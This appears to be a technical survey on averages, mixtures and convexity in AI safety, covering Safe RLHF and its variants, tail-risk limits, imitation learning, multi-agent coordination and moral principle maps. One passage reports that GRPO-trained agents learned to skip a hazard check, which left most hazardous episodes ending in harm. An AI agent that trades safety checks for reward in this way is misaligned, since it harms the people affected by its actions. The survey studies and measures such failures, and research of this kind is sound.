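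Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small open model, through three rounds of Safe RLHF, with limits of 0, −3 and −3. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the model to find new prompts that made it misbehave. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Dai and colleagues also tried fixing the weight on harm in advance, using seven values between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or safety, and the moderate ones still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

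This is a constrained Markov decision process with a single step, in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. A coin-toss mixture of two models gives each response the average of its two probabilities, so by the lemma in the last section, the models within the budget form a convex set. This holds whether the system tosses the coin once for all prompts or once for each prompt. The lemma doesn't cover a step-by-step mixture, which tosses the coin for each word and so could begin a sentence with one model and finish it with the other.

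### Safe answers can pay for harmful ones

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. They settled for a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee a limit on every possible response. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation". In its example, a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe.

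A model that exceeds its harm budget can also meet it by refusing prompts at random. Peng and colleagues measured an average cost of 6.24 for Alpaca-7B, with 56% of its responses unsafe. If a flat refusal has a cost of −12, a system that refuses a random 35% of prompts and passes the rest to Alpaca has an average cost of 0.65 × 6.24 − 0.35 × 12, or about −0.14. The system meets the limit, but 36% of its responses are still unsafe.

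This problem arises because negative costs offset positive ones in the average. In the last section no cost was below zero, so a limit of zero meant that the harm never happened. Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), prevents the offsetting by replacing each cost C with max(C, 0). The two-prompt example then averages 2.5 and fails. Convexity does not cause the problem, since the models that never give an unsafe response also form a convex set: tossing a coin between two of them cannot produce an unsafe response. The average of max(C, 0) is still linear in the response probabilities, so a limit on it still defines a convex set.

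In practice, RePO penalizes unsafe responses. It trains on safe responses for helpfulness alone and on unsafe ones for helpfulness and reduced harm. The weight on reducing harm grows as long as unsafe responses keep appearing, up to a cap.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
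| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | basic fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

When Llama was trained with Safe RLHF, its safe responses compensated for unsafe ones in the average. Its average cost was almost 7 points below zero, yet nearly a quarter of its responses were unsafe. RePO also made both models slightly more helpful according to the reward model, while Safe RLHF made both less helpful. But the cost model's scores favor RePO, since the same model supplied RePO's training signal. GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of the RePO models' responses to a different set of prompts as unsafe.

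Several later methods keep the limit on average harm but change how the system meets it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same kind of multiplier for models that handle more than text, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against harm while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

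Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test. They set aside some prompts, use them to compute an upper confidence bound on the trained model's average harm score, and release the model only if the bound is within the limit. This lets the developer choose the maximum chance of releasing a model that is over the limit, provided that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Their method met all five limits they tried, with one run at each, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. But the test limits only the average, so a model with harm scores of −10 half the time and 5 the other half would pass easily.

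Random refusal also gives up more helpfulness than necessary. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) combines a helpful model with a cautious "guardian", using a threshold tuned on sample prompts to stay within a harm budget. In tests, this achieved a better average trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness than choosing between the two models at random.

### Averages over a training run

Safe RLHF alternates between adjusting the model and adjusting the penalty for harm, and the two can oscillate. When the penalty is low, the model becomes more harmful, which raises the penalty. The model then becomes overcautious, the penalty falls, and the cycle repeats. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that the standard guarantees for such methods, called primal-dual methods, cover only the average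 over all the versions of the model that training produces, not the last version, which is the one developers deploy.

Their smallest example has one prompt and two responses. The model may give the more rewarding response with probability at most 0.3. Suppose training alternates between versions that give it with probability 0.05 and versions that give it with probability 0.55, for an average of 0.3. A developer who kept every version and picked one at random for each prompt would meet the limit, because this coin-toss mixture gives the response with the average probability. But if training stops at 0.55, the deployed model gives the response almost twice as often as the limit allows.

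A simple case shows why the cycle need not die out. Suppose one side adjusts x to increase the product xy while the other adjusts y to decrease it. The solution is (0, 0). When both take a step of size α, (x, y) moves to (x + αy, y − αx), and the squared distance from the solution grows from x² + y² to (1 + α²)(x² + y²). So (x, y) spirals outward around the solution, however small the steps are.

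Li and colleagues damp the cycle by extrapolating. If g is the latest gradient for the price of harm and g′ the one before, they use 2g − g′, which anticipates where the model is heading. They prove that the last version then converges to the solution if the algorithm can set response probabilities directly. With a neural network it only gets close, because the problem is convex in the response probabilities but not in the network's weights. (For the same reason, averaging the weights of all the versions would not carry the guarantee of the coin-toss mixture.)

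In their experiments on Alpaca-7B, the new method met the safety limit, while ordinary primal-dual training ended with worse safety. However, they deliberately made training unstable by using a step size of 0.5 for the Lagrange multiplier, whereas Dai and colleagues used 0.01 to 0.04. The experiments therefore confirm that the last version of the model can be unsafe, but they don't show that this is common in more careful training.

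### Limiting the worst 5% of outcomes

Even without compensation, an average can hide a rare disaster among many harmless responses. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm over a fixed worst fraction of outcomes. If the limit is 1 for the worst 5% of outcomes, a policy A that always causes a harm of 1 is exactly at the limit. Policy B causes a harm of 20 with probability 0.0025 and otherwise none. Its worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 0.25% with a harm of 20 and another 4.75% with no harm. Its CVaR is therefore (0.0025 × 20)/0.05 = 1, the same as policy A's.

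A fair coin-toss mixture of A and B causes 20 units of harm with probability 0.00125, 1 unit with probability 0.5, and otherwise none. Its worst 5% of outcomes includes all those with 20 units of harm, and the rest of that 5% have 1 unit each. The expected harm in this tail is (0.00125 × 20 + 0.04875 × 1)/0.05 = 1.475, almost 50% over the limit. The mixture is half as likely as B to cause a disaster, but the rest of its worst 5% comes from A, which always causes some harm.

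If a coin toss decides whether to follow policy A or policy B, the mixture's expected tail cost is at least the average of the two policies' expected tail costs. The worst 5% of A's outcomes and the worst 5% of B's together make up 5% of the mixture's outcomes, and their average cost is the average of the two tail costs. The mixture's worst 5% must be at least as bad. A limit on expected tail cost therefore does not generally define a convex set of policies. If safety meant meeting such a limit, CoCoRL could certify unsafe policies, because it approves every coin-toss mixture of its demonstrations.

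A tail limit does catch the system that refused 35% of prompts at random. Because 36% of its responses are unsafe, its worst 5% are all unsafe, and the low harm of its refusals doesn't affect the tail. Refusals can lower the tail's average harm only when fewer than 5% of all responses are unsafe.

### Why investors get the opposite answer

The same measure, expected tail cost, gives the opposite result in financial risk theory. In 1999 Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed conditions that a "coherent" measure of financial risk should meet, and expected tail cost meets them. Two of the conditions are that the risk of holding two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks, and that doubling a position doubles its risk. Together these imply that half of one acceptable position plus half of another is also acceptable, so the set of acceptable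 positions, known as the acceptance set, is convex.

Suppose A and B are investments and the costs are losses. An investor who puts half the money into each loses 10.5 with probability 0.0025 and 0.5 otherwise. The expected tail cost is (0.0025 × 10.5 + 0.0475 × 0.5)/0.05 = 1, which is within the limit.

| Blend of A and B | Possible costs | Expected tail cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss mixture | 20 (0.125%), 1 (50%), 0 (49.875%) | 1.475 |
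| Pointwise average | 10.5 (0.25%), 0.5 (99.75%) | 1 |

Expected tail cost depends only on the probabilities of the different results. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) calls such measures law-invariant. The two blends get different verdicts because their results have different probabilities. The investor holds both positions in every scenario, so B's disaster is as likely as before but half the size. The coin toss makes the disaster half as likely but leaves it at full size.

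The financial result also holds for any two positions. In the portfolio's worst 5% of scenarios, A's average loss is at most A's expected tail cost, and the same is true of B. The portfolio's expected tail cost is therefore at most the average of A's and B's, while the expected tail cost of a coin-toss mixture is at least that average.

AI developers can rarely use the financial result, because a chatbot choosing between two responses produces the full consequences of one, not half the consequences of each. Averaging two actions also doesn't necessarily average their harms, as the half doses of drugs X and Y showed. But the result could apply if the developer measured harm over a whole day's traffic. Suppose two models each handle half the conversations, and each model's daily harm is proportional to its share. Each day's total harm is then the average of what the two models would have caused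 that day if each had handled all the traffic. A limit on harm in the worst 5% of days would therefore allow the blend if it allowed each model alone.

Another limit on rare harms, a cap on the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold, behaves differently. That probability is linear in a coin-toss mixture, so mixing two acceptable policies stays within the cap. But an investor who splits money between two acceptable investments can exceed it. Suppose two independent investments each lose money with probability 4%, so both meet a 5% cap on the chance of a loss. If a loss on either one outweighs any gain on the other, putting half the money in each loses money with probability 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%.

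Another option is the entropic risk, (1/β) log E[e^(βC)] with β > 0, which gives exponentially more weight to higher costs. Keeping it below L is the same as keeping E[e^(βC)] below e^(βL). That expectation is linear in the probabilities, so a coin-toss mixture of two behaviors that meet the limit also meets it. According to *Monetary Measures of Risk*, entropic risk is also convex in the financial sense.

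| Limit on | Coin-toss mixture of two acceptable policies | Pointwise average of two acceptable costs |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | acceptable | acceptable |
| Average of the worst 5% | may break the limit | acceptable |
| Probability of exceeding a threshold | acceptable | may break the limit |
| Entropic risk | acceptable | acceptable |

### Training language models against rare harms

Researchers have tried all three measures of rare harm on language models. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) targets rare but highly undesirable outputs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual CVaR objective, which maximizes the average reward over the worst fraction of responses rather than all of them.

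*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model. It sorts both models' costs from lowest to highest, compares them rank by rank, and requires a minimum total improvement. If only the highest costs are counted, this becomes a requirement on expected tail cost. The cost model used in training classified 97% of that version's responses as safe, against 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. That version had a lower expected tail cost than Safe RLHF, but its average cost was higher and its responses were less helpful. The requirement adds up the improvements without subtracting the increases, so a model can meet it even if some of its high costs exceed the reference model's.

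Fine-tuning a model on new data can weaken its earlier safety training. To limit this, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, start with a set of prompts paired with safe responses. For each pair, they measure how much fine-tuning raises the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the safe response. They allow the loss to rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the pairs. They prove that limiting the average rise does not control how often large rises occur. For instance, an average limit of 0.1 would allow a rise of 1.1 on 9% of the pairs.

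Counting violations gives a training algorithm no useful gradient, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with an upper bound. With their main settings, a rise of Δ contributes max(10Δ, 0), and the average contribution may be at most 0.05. Training therefore limits the average of max(Δ, 0) to 0.005. This is an average limit after all, but improvements don't offset rises, much as in RePO, and the limit is strict enough to guarantee the 5% cap.

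The stricter limit also restores convexity, which the original cap lacks because it counts pairs rather than outcomes. Suppose one model stops giving the safe response on 5% of the pairs, and another does so on a different 5%. A mixture that picks between them by coin toss gives the safe response about half its former probability on all 10%. This raises the loss on those pairs by log 2, or about 0.69, so the mixture breaks the cap although each model meets it. The stricter limit excludes both models. Any mixture of two models that meet the stricter limit also meets it, because the mixture's loss on each pair is at most the average of theirs. In experiments on three models, the method outperformed earlier defenses when half the fine-tuning data was harmful.

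Rare harms matter especially for agents that run commands or edit files, since one bad action can be irreversible. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave such agents harmless requests with an occasional hidden hazard. Checking for the hazard slightly reduced the reward every time. They compared their method, Tail-Aware Post-training (TAP), with GRPO, a standard method that maximizes average reward by comparing several attempts at the same task. TAP instead maximizes a version of entropic risk for rewards, which gives the worst attempts the most weight.

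On the CAPE-Bench benchmark, training with GRPO taught Qwen3-8B to skip the check. When a hazard was present, the share of episodes that ended in harm rose from 31.2% before training to 86.3% after. The share was 91.4% when a Lagrange multiplier was added to GRPO, and zero with TAP. TAP also completed 94.9% of the hazard-free tasks, more than GRPO did. TAP did less well on SafeTask, the researchers' own benchmark, where it still caused harm in 66.5% of hazardous episodes, compared with 91.6% before training and 99.7% after GRPO.

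GRPO also did badly because it rescales the rewards within each group of attempts. If one attempt in eight ends in disaster and the others all earn the same reward, the disaster's rescaled score is −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty is 10 or 1,000. So multiplying the penalties by 4 or 8 did little to make the agents check. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that without the rescaling, a larger penalty could make checking worthwhile even for an agent that maximizes its average reward.

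## Averaged actions and mixed conventions

A robot that learns by copying people can blend their behavior even if nobody intended it to. Suppose demonstrators drive a cart down a corridor with a post in the middle. Half pass one meter to the left of the post and half one meter to the right, so every demonstration is safe. In behavior cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, a neural network learns to predict what a demonstrator would do from what the robot observes. If training minimizes the squared error of these predictions, the network learns the average of the demonstrated actions, which steers the cart into the post.

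### Why squared error gives the average

Let y be the position at which a demonstrator passes the post, −1 for left and +1 for right, and let m be the mean of y. If the network predicts a, its error is a − y = (a − m) + (m − y). Squaring this and taking the expectation gives

E[(a − y)²] = (a − m)² + E[(y − m)²].

The cross term disappears because m − y averages to zero. The last term does not depend on a, so the best prediction is a = m, which here is 0, the position of the post. Its expected squared error is 1. Predicting +1, which is safe, gives a squared error of 0 for half the demonstrations and 4 for the other half, an average of 2. The safe pass therefore has twice the expected squared error of the collision.

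More demonstrations only make the estimate of the mean more accurate. An uneven split may not help either. If 70% of the demonstrators pass on the right, the mean is 0.4, and the cart still hits the post if it needs half a meter of clearance. Minimizing the absolute error instead would give the median, which is +1 here and safe. But with an even split, every position from −1 to +1 has the same absolute error, including the position of the post.

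This is a pointwise average of actions, and it fails for the same reason as the half doses of two drugs. According to *Hyper-DP3* (2026), averaging modes (the separate clusters in the demonstrated behavior) leads to poor or unsafe behavior in robots that handle objects.

### Predicting more than one answer

Christopher Bishop's *Mixture Density Networks* (1994) replaced the single prediction with a probability distribution. For each input x, the network outputs the weights, centers and widths of several bell curves, which add up to

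p(y | x) = w₁(x) N(y; μ₁(x), σ₁(x)²) + … + w_K(x) N(y; μ_K(x), σ_K(x)²).

Training maximizes the probability of the demonstrated actions. With one curve of fixed width, this is the same as minimizing squared error. With two curves, the network can center one on each side of the post. If each has a width of 0.1, the probability density at the post is more than 10²¹ times lower than at either center. But the mean of the distribution is still 0, the position of the post, so the robot has to draw a sample or choose a peak instead.

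Bishop tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. The arm can reach many points with its elbow bent either way, and averaging the joint angles of the two solutions puts the hand somewhere else. Choosing the most probable solution from a mixture density network reduced the typical positioning error about tenfold compared with squared-error training.

The designer still has to choose the number of curves. Also, if the robot draws a new sample at every step, it may mix two safe routes, steering left, then right, then left again, and still reach the post.

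Diffusion policies address both problems. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) generates a whole sequence of actions by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. Designers train the network to predict noise added to demonstrated actions, usually by minimizing squared error. The network still learns an average, but it weights each demonstration by how likely it was to produce the noisy value. In the corridor, suppose the noisy position is a = y + σε, where y is the original position and ε is standard normal noise. The best squared-error estimate of y is then tanh(a/σ²). For a = 0.2 and σ = 1, this is about 0.2, close to the middle. When σ falls to 0.2, the estimate for the same a rises above 0.999, because nearly all the weight is on demonstrations from one side of the post.

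In one Diffusion Policy experiment, a robot had to push a T-shaped block and could go around it on either side. The policy learned both routes and kept to one in each run. Earlier methods favored one route or failed to commit to either. Across tasks from four robot benchmarks, Diffusion Policy outperformed earlier methods by an average of 46.9%.

Researchers still build on this approach. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes a shift from regression to diffusion and the related technique of flow matching. *GR-VIP* (2026) uses diffusion to generate sequences of linear and angular velocities, so a robot can keep several valid behaviors from its demonstrations. The robot replans as it moves and blends successive plans to keep its motion smooth. This is harmless while both plans pass an obstacle on the same side, but blending a left plan with a right one would bring back the original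 problem.

Even a well-trained diffusion policy can still end in the middle. If noise enters only at the start, the final position is normally a continuous function of that noise. Some starting values lead to −1 and others to +1, so by the intermediate value theorem some lead to 0, though good training makes these rare.

### Covering free space with convex pieces

If the designer has a map of the obstacles, a planner can avoid the post without learning from anyone. The free space in the corridor is not convex, but four overlapping rectangles cover it: one before the post, one after it and one on each side. Because each rectangle is convex, a straight segment with both ends in the same rectangle doesn't need to be checked for collisions. Neither does a Bézier curve, a smooth curve defined by a few control points, if those points all lie in the same rectangle, because the curve stays inside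 their convex hull.

*Motion Planning around Obstacles with Convex Optimization* (2022), by Tobia Marcucci, Mark Petersen, David von Wrangel and Russ Tedrake, turns this into a planning method based on graphs of convex sets. Each convex region is a node, and an edge connects two regions that overlap. The planner must choose a sequence of regions and a smooth curve through them. Choosing the sequence is the hard part, because each edge is either used or not. The method first allows edges to be used fractionally, so the solution might put half a path on the left of the post and half on the right. It then treats the fractions as probabilities, samples several complete paths, optimizes the curve for each and keeps the best, without ever averaging the left and right curves.

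This repair has several drawbacks. Someone has to find the regions first, and covering even a flat map with the fewest convex pieces is NP-hard if the map contains obstacles. For a robot arm, the space has one dimension per joint, and the obstacles in it have curved boundaries. Practical algorithms grow large convex regions and leave some of the free space uncovered, which is safe but can exclude a good route. Finding the shortest path through a graph of convex sets is also NP-hard in general, although the relaxation often gives a nearly optimal answer. And if an obstacle moves, regions that were safe may no longer be.

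### Two drivers and two coins

A cart can pass the post on either side, but two drivers approaching each other have to agree. Suppose each can keep to their own left or their own right. Each driver gets 1 if they choose the same side and pass safely, and 0 if they choose different sides and block each other. Two conventions therefore work: both always keep left, or both always keep right. Now suppose the drivers mix these conventions, either by each tossing a separate coin or by both following one shared signal.

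| First driver, second driver | Separate coins | Shared signal |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Left, right | 1/4 | 0 |
| Right, left | 1/4 | 0 |
| Right, right | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In both columns, each driver keeps left half the time, but the drivers clash half the time when they flip separate coins and never when they follow a shared signal.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Both drivers keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, as is both keeping right. So is tossing separate fair coins, because neither side is then better against the other driver's coin. But suppose both drivers keep left with probability 3/4. Either one could raise the chance of a safe pass from 5/8 to 3/4 by always keeping left, so this is not an equilibrium. Of all the blends between "always left" and "always right", only the even one is a Nash equilibrium, and it has the most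 clashes. The set of Nash equilibria in this game is therefore three separate points. (In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the Nash equilibria do form a convex set.)

Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974 to allow for shared signals. A mediator, such as a traffic light, draws a pair of actions from a known distribution μ and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. If u is the first player's payoff, that player's condition for every recommended action a and every alternative a′ is

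Σ μ(a, b) [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other player's actions b. The second player has matching conditions. All of them are linear in μ, so each defines a half-space. Together with the requirement that the probabilities be non-negative and add up to one, they define a polytope, which is convex. For the two drivers, they say that neither mismatched pair may be more likely than either matched pair.

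Nash equilibria satisfy the same inequalities, but the players must also act independently, so μ(a, b) must equal p(a)q(b) for some p and q. The average of two such products is usually not a product. For example, the shared signal in the table is the average of two Nash equilibria, but no pair of independent drivers can reproduce it.

A correlated equilibrium need not be a good outcome, though. Each party flipping its own fair coin is also a correlated equilibrium, but their choices can clash. Convexity guarantees that a public coin toss between two stable arrangements is also stable, and if neither arrangement ever causes a clash, the coin toss doesn't either.

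### Hanabi with strangers

AI agents that learn in separate training runs have no shared signal, such as a traffic light, to coordinate their actions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues illustrated this problem with ten levers in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Two strangers each pull a lever, and they earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. An agent trained through self-play, that is, with a copy of itself, settles on one of the nine. When paired with a stranger trained the same way, it earns only 1/9 on average. They would both earn 0.9 by pulling the tenth lever, which is the only one they can identify without prior agreement.

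Other-Play trains agents to find such solutions. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways to relabel it that change nothing important. During training, each agent sees the game under its own random relabeling, so an arbitrary convention stops working even when an agent plays with a copy of itself.

Hu and colleagues tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they share a limited supply of hints about a card's color or number, so good teams develop conventions about what a hint means. For Other-Play, the symmetries were permutations of the colors. The "strangers" below are agents from separate runs of the same training method. The extra task is predicting whether a card is playable. The last row comes from a later paper, *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies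 in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025).

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Self-play with high randomness (2025) | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The problem does not show up in scores with training partners. In one failed pairing, an agent gave a color hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play also helped agents play with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

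Forkel and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping their choices random during training, then had them always take the most probable action afterwards. This method doesn't need a list of symmetries. Entropy, the measure of randomness, is strictly concave in the action probabilities, so it has a single peak. Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of the training, enough of this reward leads every run to the same policy. That policy isn't always good, because in some games agents that random are too unreliable for their partners to risk cooperating with them.

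*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) examined whether strangers from the same code are too similar to be a fair test. It compared 11 implementations of Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative card game. Agents scored 4.89 on average with strangers from the same implementation and 4.85 with strangers from others.

But Forkel and colleagues' high-randomness agents played poorly with a stranger that follows human conventions. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) paired them with a Hanabi bot that follows a written set of these conventions. The agents scored 24.43 with each other and 4.41 with the bot. Chirra and colleagues then had language models write Hanabi-playing programs. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 with the bot, and 20.25 when the model had first read the conventions, which helped the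 players coordinate as the traffic light does for drivers.

### Conventions among language models

Language models also run into conflicting conventions. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal by turning a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "on" usually means the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 called "on means dog" the natural convention. Either convention would have worked if both models had used it. When Hayler and colleagues gave the models a short written rule against relying on arbitrary conventions, they consistently chose to reveal the animal, which guaranteed 5 points. In other games, though, the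 rule made agents play safe when they could have developed a convention as they went along.

More capable models and more thorough preparation can overcome some of these failures. Chirra and colleagues let models test and revise their programs for up to two hours before meeting strangers. In one layout of Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, ordinary self-play agents scored 172 with their training partners and 36 with strangers. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196, respectively.

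Knowing that a partner runs the same model can partly replace a signal. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models this before they played single-round games without communication. They scored results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of two-player game. But when the players had to choose different actions, several smaller models scored below −0.5. Two copies that reason identically can easily choose the same action, but they have no way to decide which of them should choose a different one.

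In larger groups, repeated play can produce a shared convention. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played in random pairs, choosing from ten names and earning points for a match. The groups settled on a single name, although a large enough minority that always used another name could overturn it. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026), each of 16 agents played only with three fixed neighbors. In networks with tight clusters, agents that remembered their last ten games matched about 89% of the time, yet several conventions tended to survive, so a high average match rate does not show that the whole group shares one convention. Agents that linked different clusters matched less often because their neighbors used different conventions.

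### When does a compromise beat a coin toss?

In his 2020 essay *Convex and Concave Dispositions*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin asks the same question about large decisions, namely whether it is better to take something halfway between two options or to toss a coin and commit fully to one. He would much rather live under an even compromise between anarcho-capitalism and Soviet communism than under one of the two chosen by coin toss. Similarly, he favored moderate limits on Bitcoin's block size over very small or very large ones. People who share this preference may point out that both extreme heat and extreme cold can kill. Those who prefer to commit warn that a group without focus does nothing well, or that a middle position won't hold because each concession leads to another.

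If f(x) is the value of option x, a compromise between a and b is better than a coin toss when f((a + b)/2) is greater than (f(a) + f(b))/2. This is always true if f is strictly concave, meaning that its graph curves downward. For example, let x be the difference from a comfortable temperature and let f(x) = −x². Options at −1 and +1 are each worth −1, while the midpoint is worth 0, so the compromise is better. For the cart passing the post, a rough measure of value is f(x) = x², which grows with the distance from the post. The two options are now worth 1 each and the midpoint is worth 0, so a coin toss is better. The same may be true for an army that could win on either of two fronts, if splitting it would let the enemy defeat each half separately.

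The terms can be confusing, because a concave value function gives a convex set of acceptable options. If a and b are both worth at least some minimum, concavity ensures that everything between them is too. With the convex function x², a minimum of 1 permits x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1 but nothing between.

Buterin's comparison assumes that a single coin flip decides for everyone. A country could choose its side of the road by lottery and do well either way. If each town held its own lottery, drivers would meet head-on at about half the borders between towns.

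## Moral principles as regions in a space of cases

Designers can also represent situations as points and ask which moral principle applies to each one. The philosopher Martin Peterson proposed this in a 2017 book on the ethics of technology, and later offered it as a way to align machines with human values. The designer first makes a map that places morally similar cases close together, including some paradigm cases where it is clear which principle applies. For each new case, the machine applies the principle of the nearest paradigm case, so designers don't have to assign a numerical value to every outcome in advance. A blend here is a pointwise average of two cases' positions on the map, and the convexity question is whether a principle that governs two cases also governs the cases between them.

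### Concepts as regions

Peterson took the geometry from Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University. In Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, points represent objects, distances represent how different the objects seem, and concepts are regions. The space of colors, for example, has three dimensions: hue, saturation and brightness. Light blue is close to ice blue and far from mahogany red.

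Gärdenfors proposes that natural concepts, the ones people easily learn and use to generalize, are convex. If two shades are blue, so is every shade between them. This excludes artificial concepts such as Nelson Goodman's "grue", which covers things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. In a space of colors and times, grue consists of a green region before the date and a blue region after it, and a straight line from a point in one to a point in the other can pass outside both.

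Hernández-Conde's *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* discusses four of Gärdenfors's reasons for thinking that concepts are convex regions. People classify things by their similarity to typical examples, which produces convex regions under ordinary distance. Classifying this way also saves effort, since a child who remembers a few typical birds and fish can classify a penguin without learning a definition. Studies of perception have found convex regions for colors and vowels. Finally, convex concepts help people communicate.

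The last reason relies on a model by the linguist Gerhard Jäger. In it, a speaker sees a shade of color and picks one of a few words to describe it. The listener associates each word with one shade, and both score higher the closer that shade is to the one the speaker saw. Over many rounds, speakers learn to use the word whose shade is nearest. This divides the space of shades into convex regions if distance is measured in a straight line.

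### Five principles and their paradigm cases

Peterson's map has five principles, each of which sets a condition that an option must meet to be right.

| Principle | Condition |
|---|---|
| Cost–benefit | Its net benefit is at least as large as that of every alternative |
| Precaution | It includes reasonable measures against uncertain but non-negligible threats |
| Sustainability | It does not significantly deplete natural, social or economic resources in the long term |
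| Autonomy | It does not reduce the independence, self-governance or freedom of the people affected |
| Fairness | It does not lead to unfair inequalities among the people affected |

Shea (2019), in a review of *The Ethics of Technology*, describes two ways to find a paradigm case. One is to choose an obviously typical case, such as China's internet censorship for the autonomy principle. The other is to collect cases the principle clearly covers and take their average position. This average is a convex combination of those cases, so it is guaranteed to fall within the principle's region only if that region is convex.

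Normally a single principle decides each case, without being weighed against the others. But when a principle has several paradigm cases, its region can overlap with those of other principles. Peterson considers acts in an overlap partly right and partly wrong. According to Shrader-Frechette, in another review of *The Ethics of Technology*, Peterson lets the agent choose among these acts at random, as long as each conflicting principle is given due weight. This is a coin-toss mixture for a single decision, but tossing again at every step of a long plan would make it a step-by-step mixture, which can be unsafe.

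### When is a principle's region convex?

Let p be the paradigm case of one principle and q that of another. Under ordinary straight-line distance, a case x belongs with p if |x − p|² ≤ |x − q|². Expanding both sides gives

|x|² − 2p·x + |p|² ≤ |x|² − 2q·x + |q|².

The |x|² terms cancel, which leaves

2(q − p)·x ≤ |q|² − |p|².

Since p and q are fixed, this is one linear inequality in x, so it defines a half-space. With five principles and one paradigm case each, a principle's region is the intersection of four half-spaces, which is convex. Mathematicians call this division of the space a Voronoi tessellation.

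The proof fails if the distances have different weights, because the |x|² terms no longer cancel. Hernández-Conde suggests that people may be quicker to apply a concept if they have seen many examples of it. Someone who has met hundreds of dogs but only a few foxes might take an unusual fox for a dog. One of his formulas multiplies the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so the distance doubles when n is 1 and barely changes when n is in the hundreds.

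Suppose a machine has learned the cost–benefit principle from a great many cases, with a prototype at (0, 0) and a weight of about 1. It has learned the autonomy principle from one case at (3, 0), which has a weight of 2. The cost–benefit principle then governs a case (x, y) if

√(x² + y²) ≤ 2√((x − 3)² + y²),

which simplifies to (x − 4)² + y² ≥ 4. The autonomy principle governs only a disc of radius 2 around (4, 0), and the cost–benefit principle governs everything outside it. Cases at (4, 3) and (4, −3) both fall under cost–benefit, but their midpoint (4, 0) falls under autonomy.

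Giving a principle several paradigm cases can also make its region non-convex, even with ordinary distance. If fairness has paradigm cases at 0 and 10 on a one-dimensional map and autonomy has one at 5, fairness governs everything below 2.5 and above 7.5, but not the middle. Each paradigm case has a convex region, but the principle covers the union of those regions, which need not be convex.

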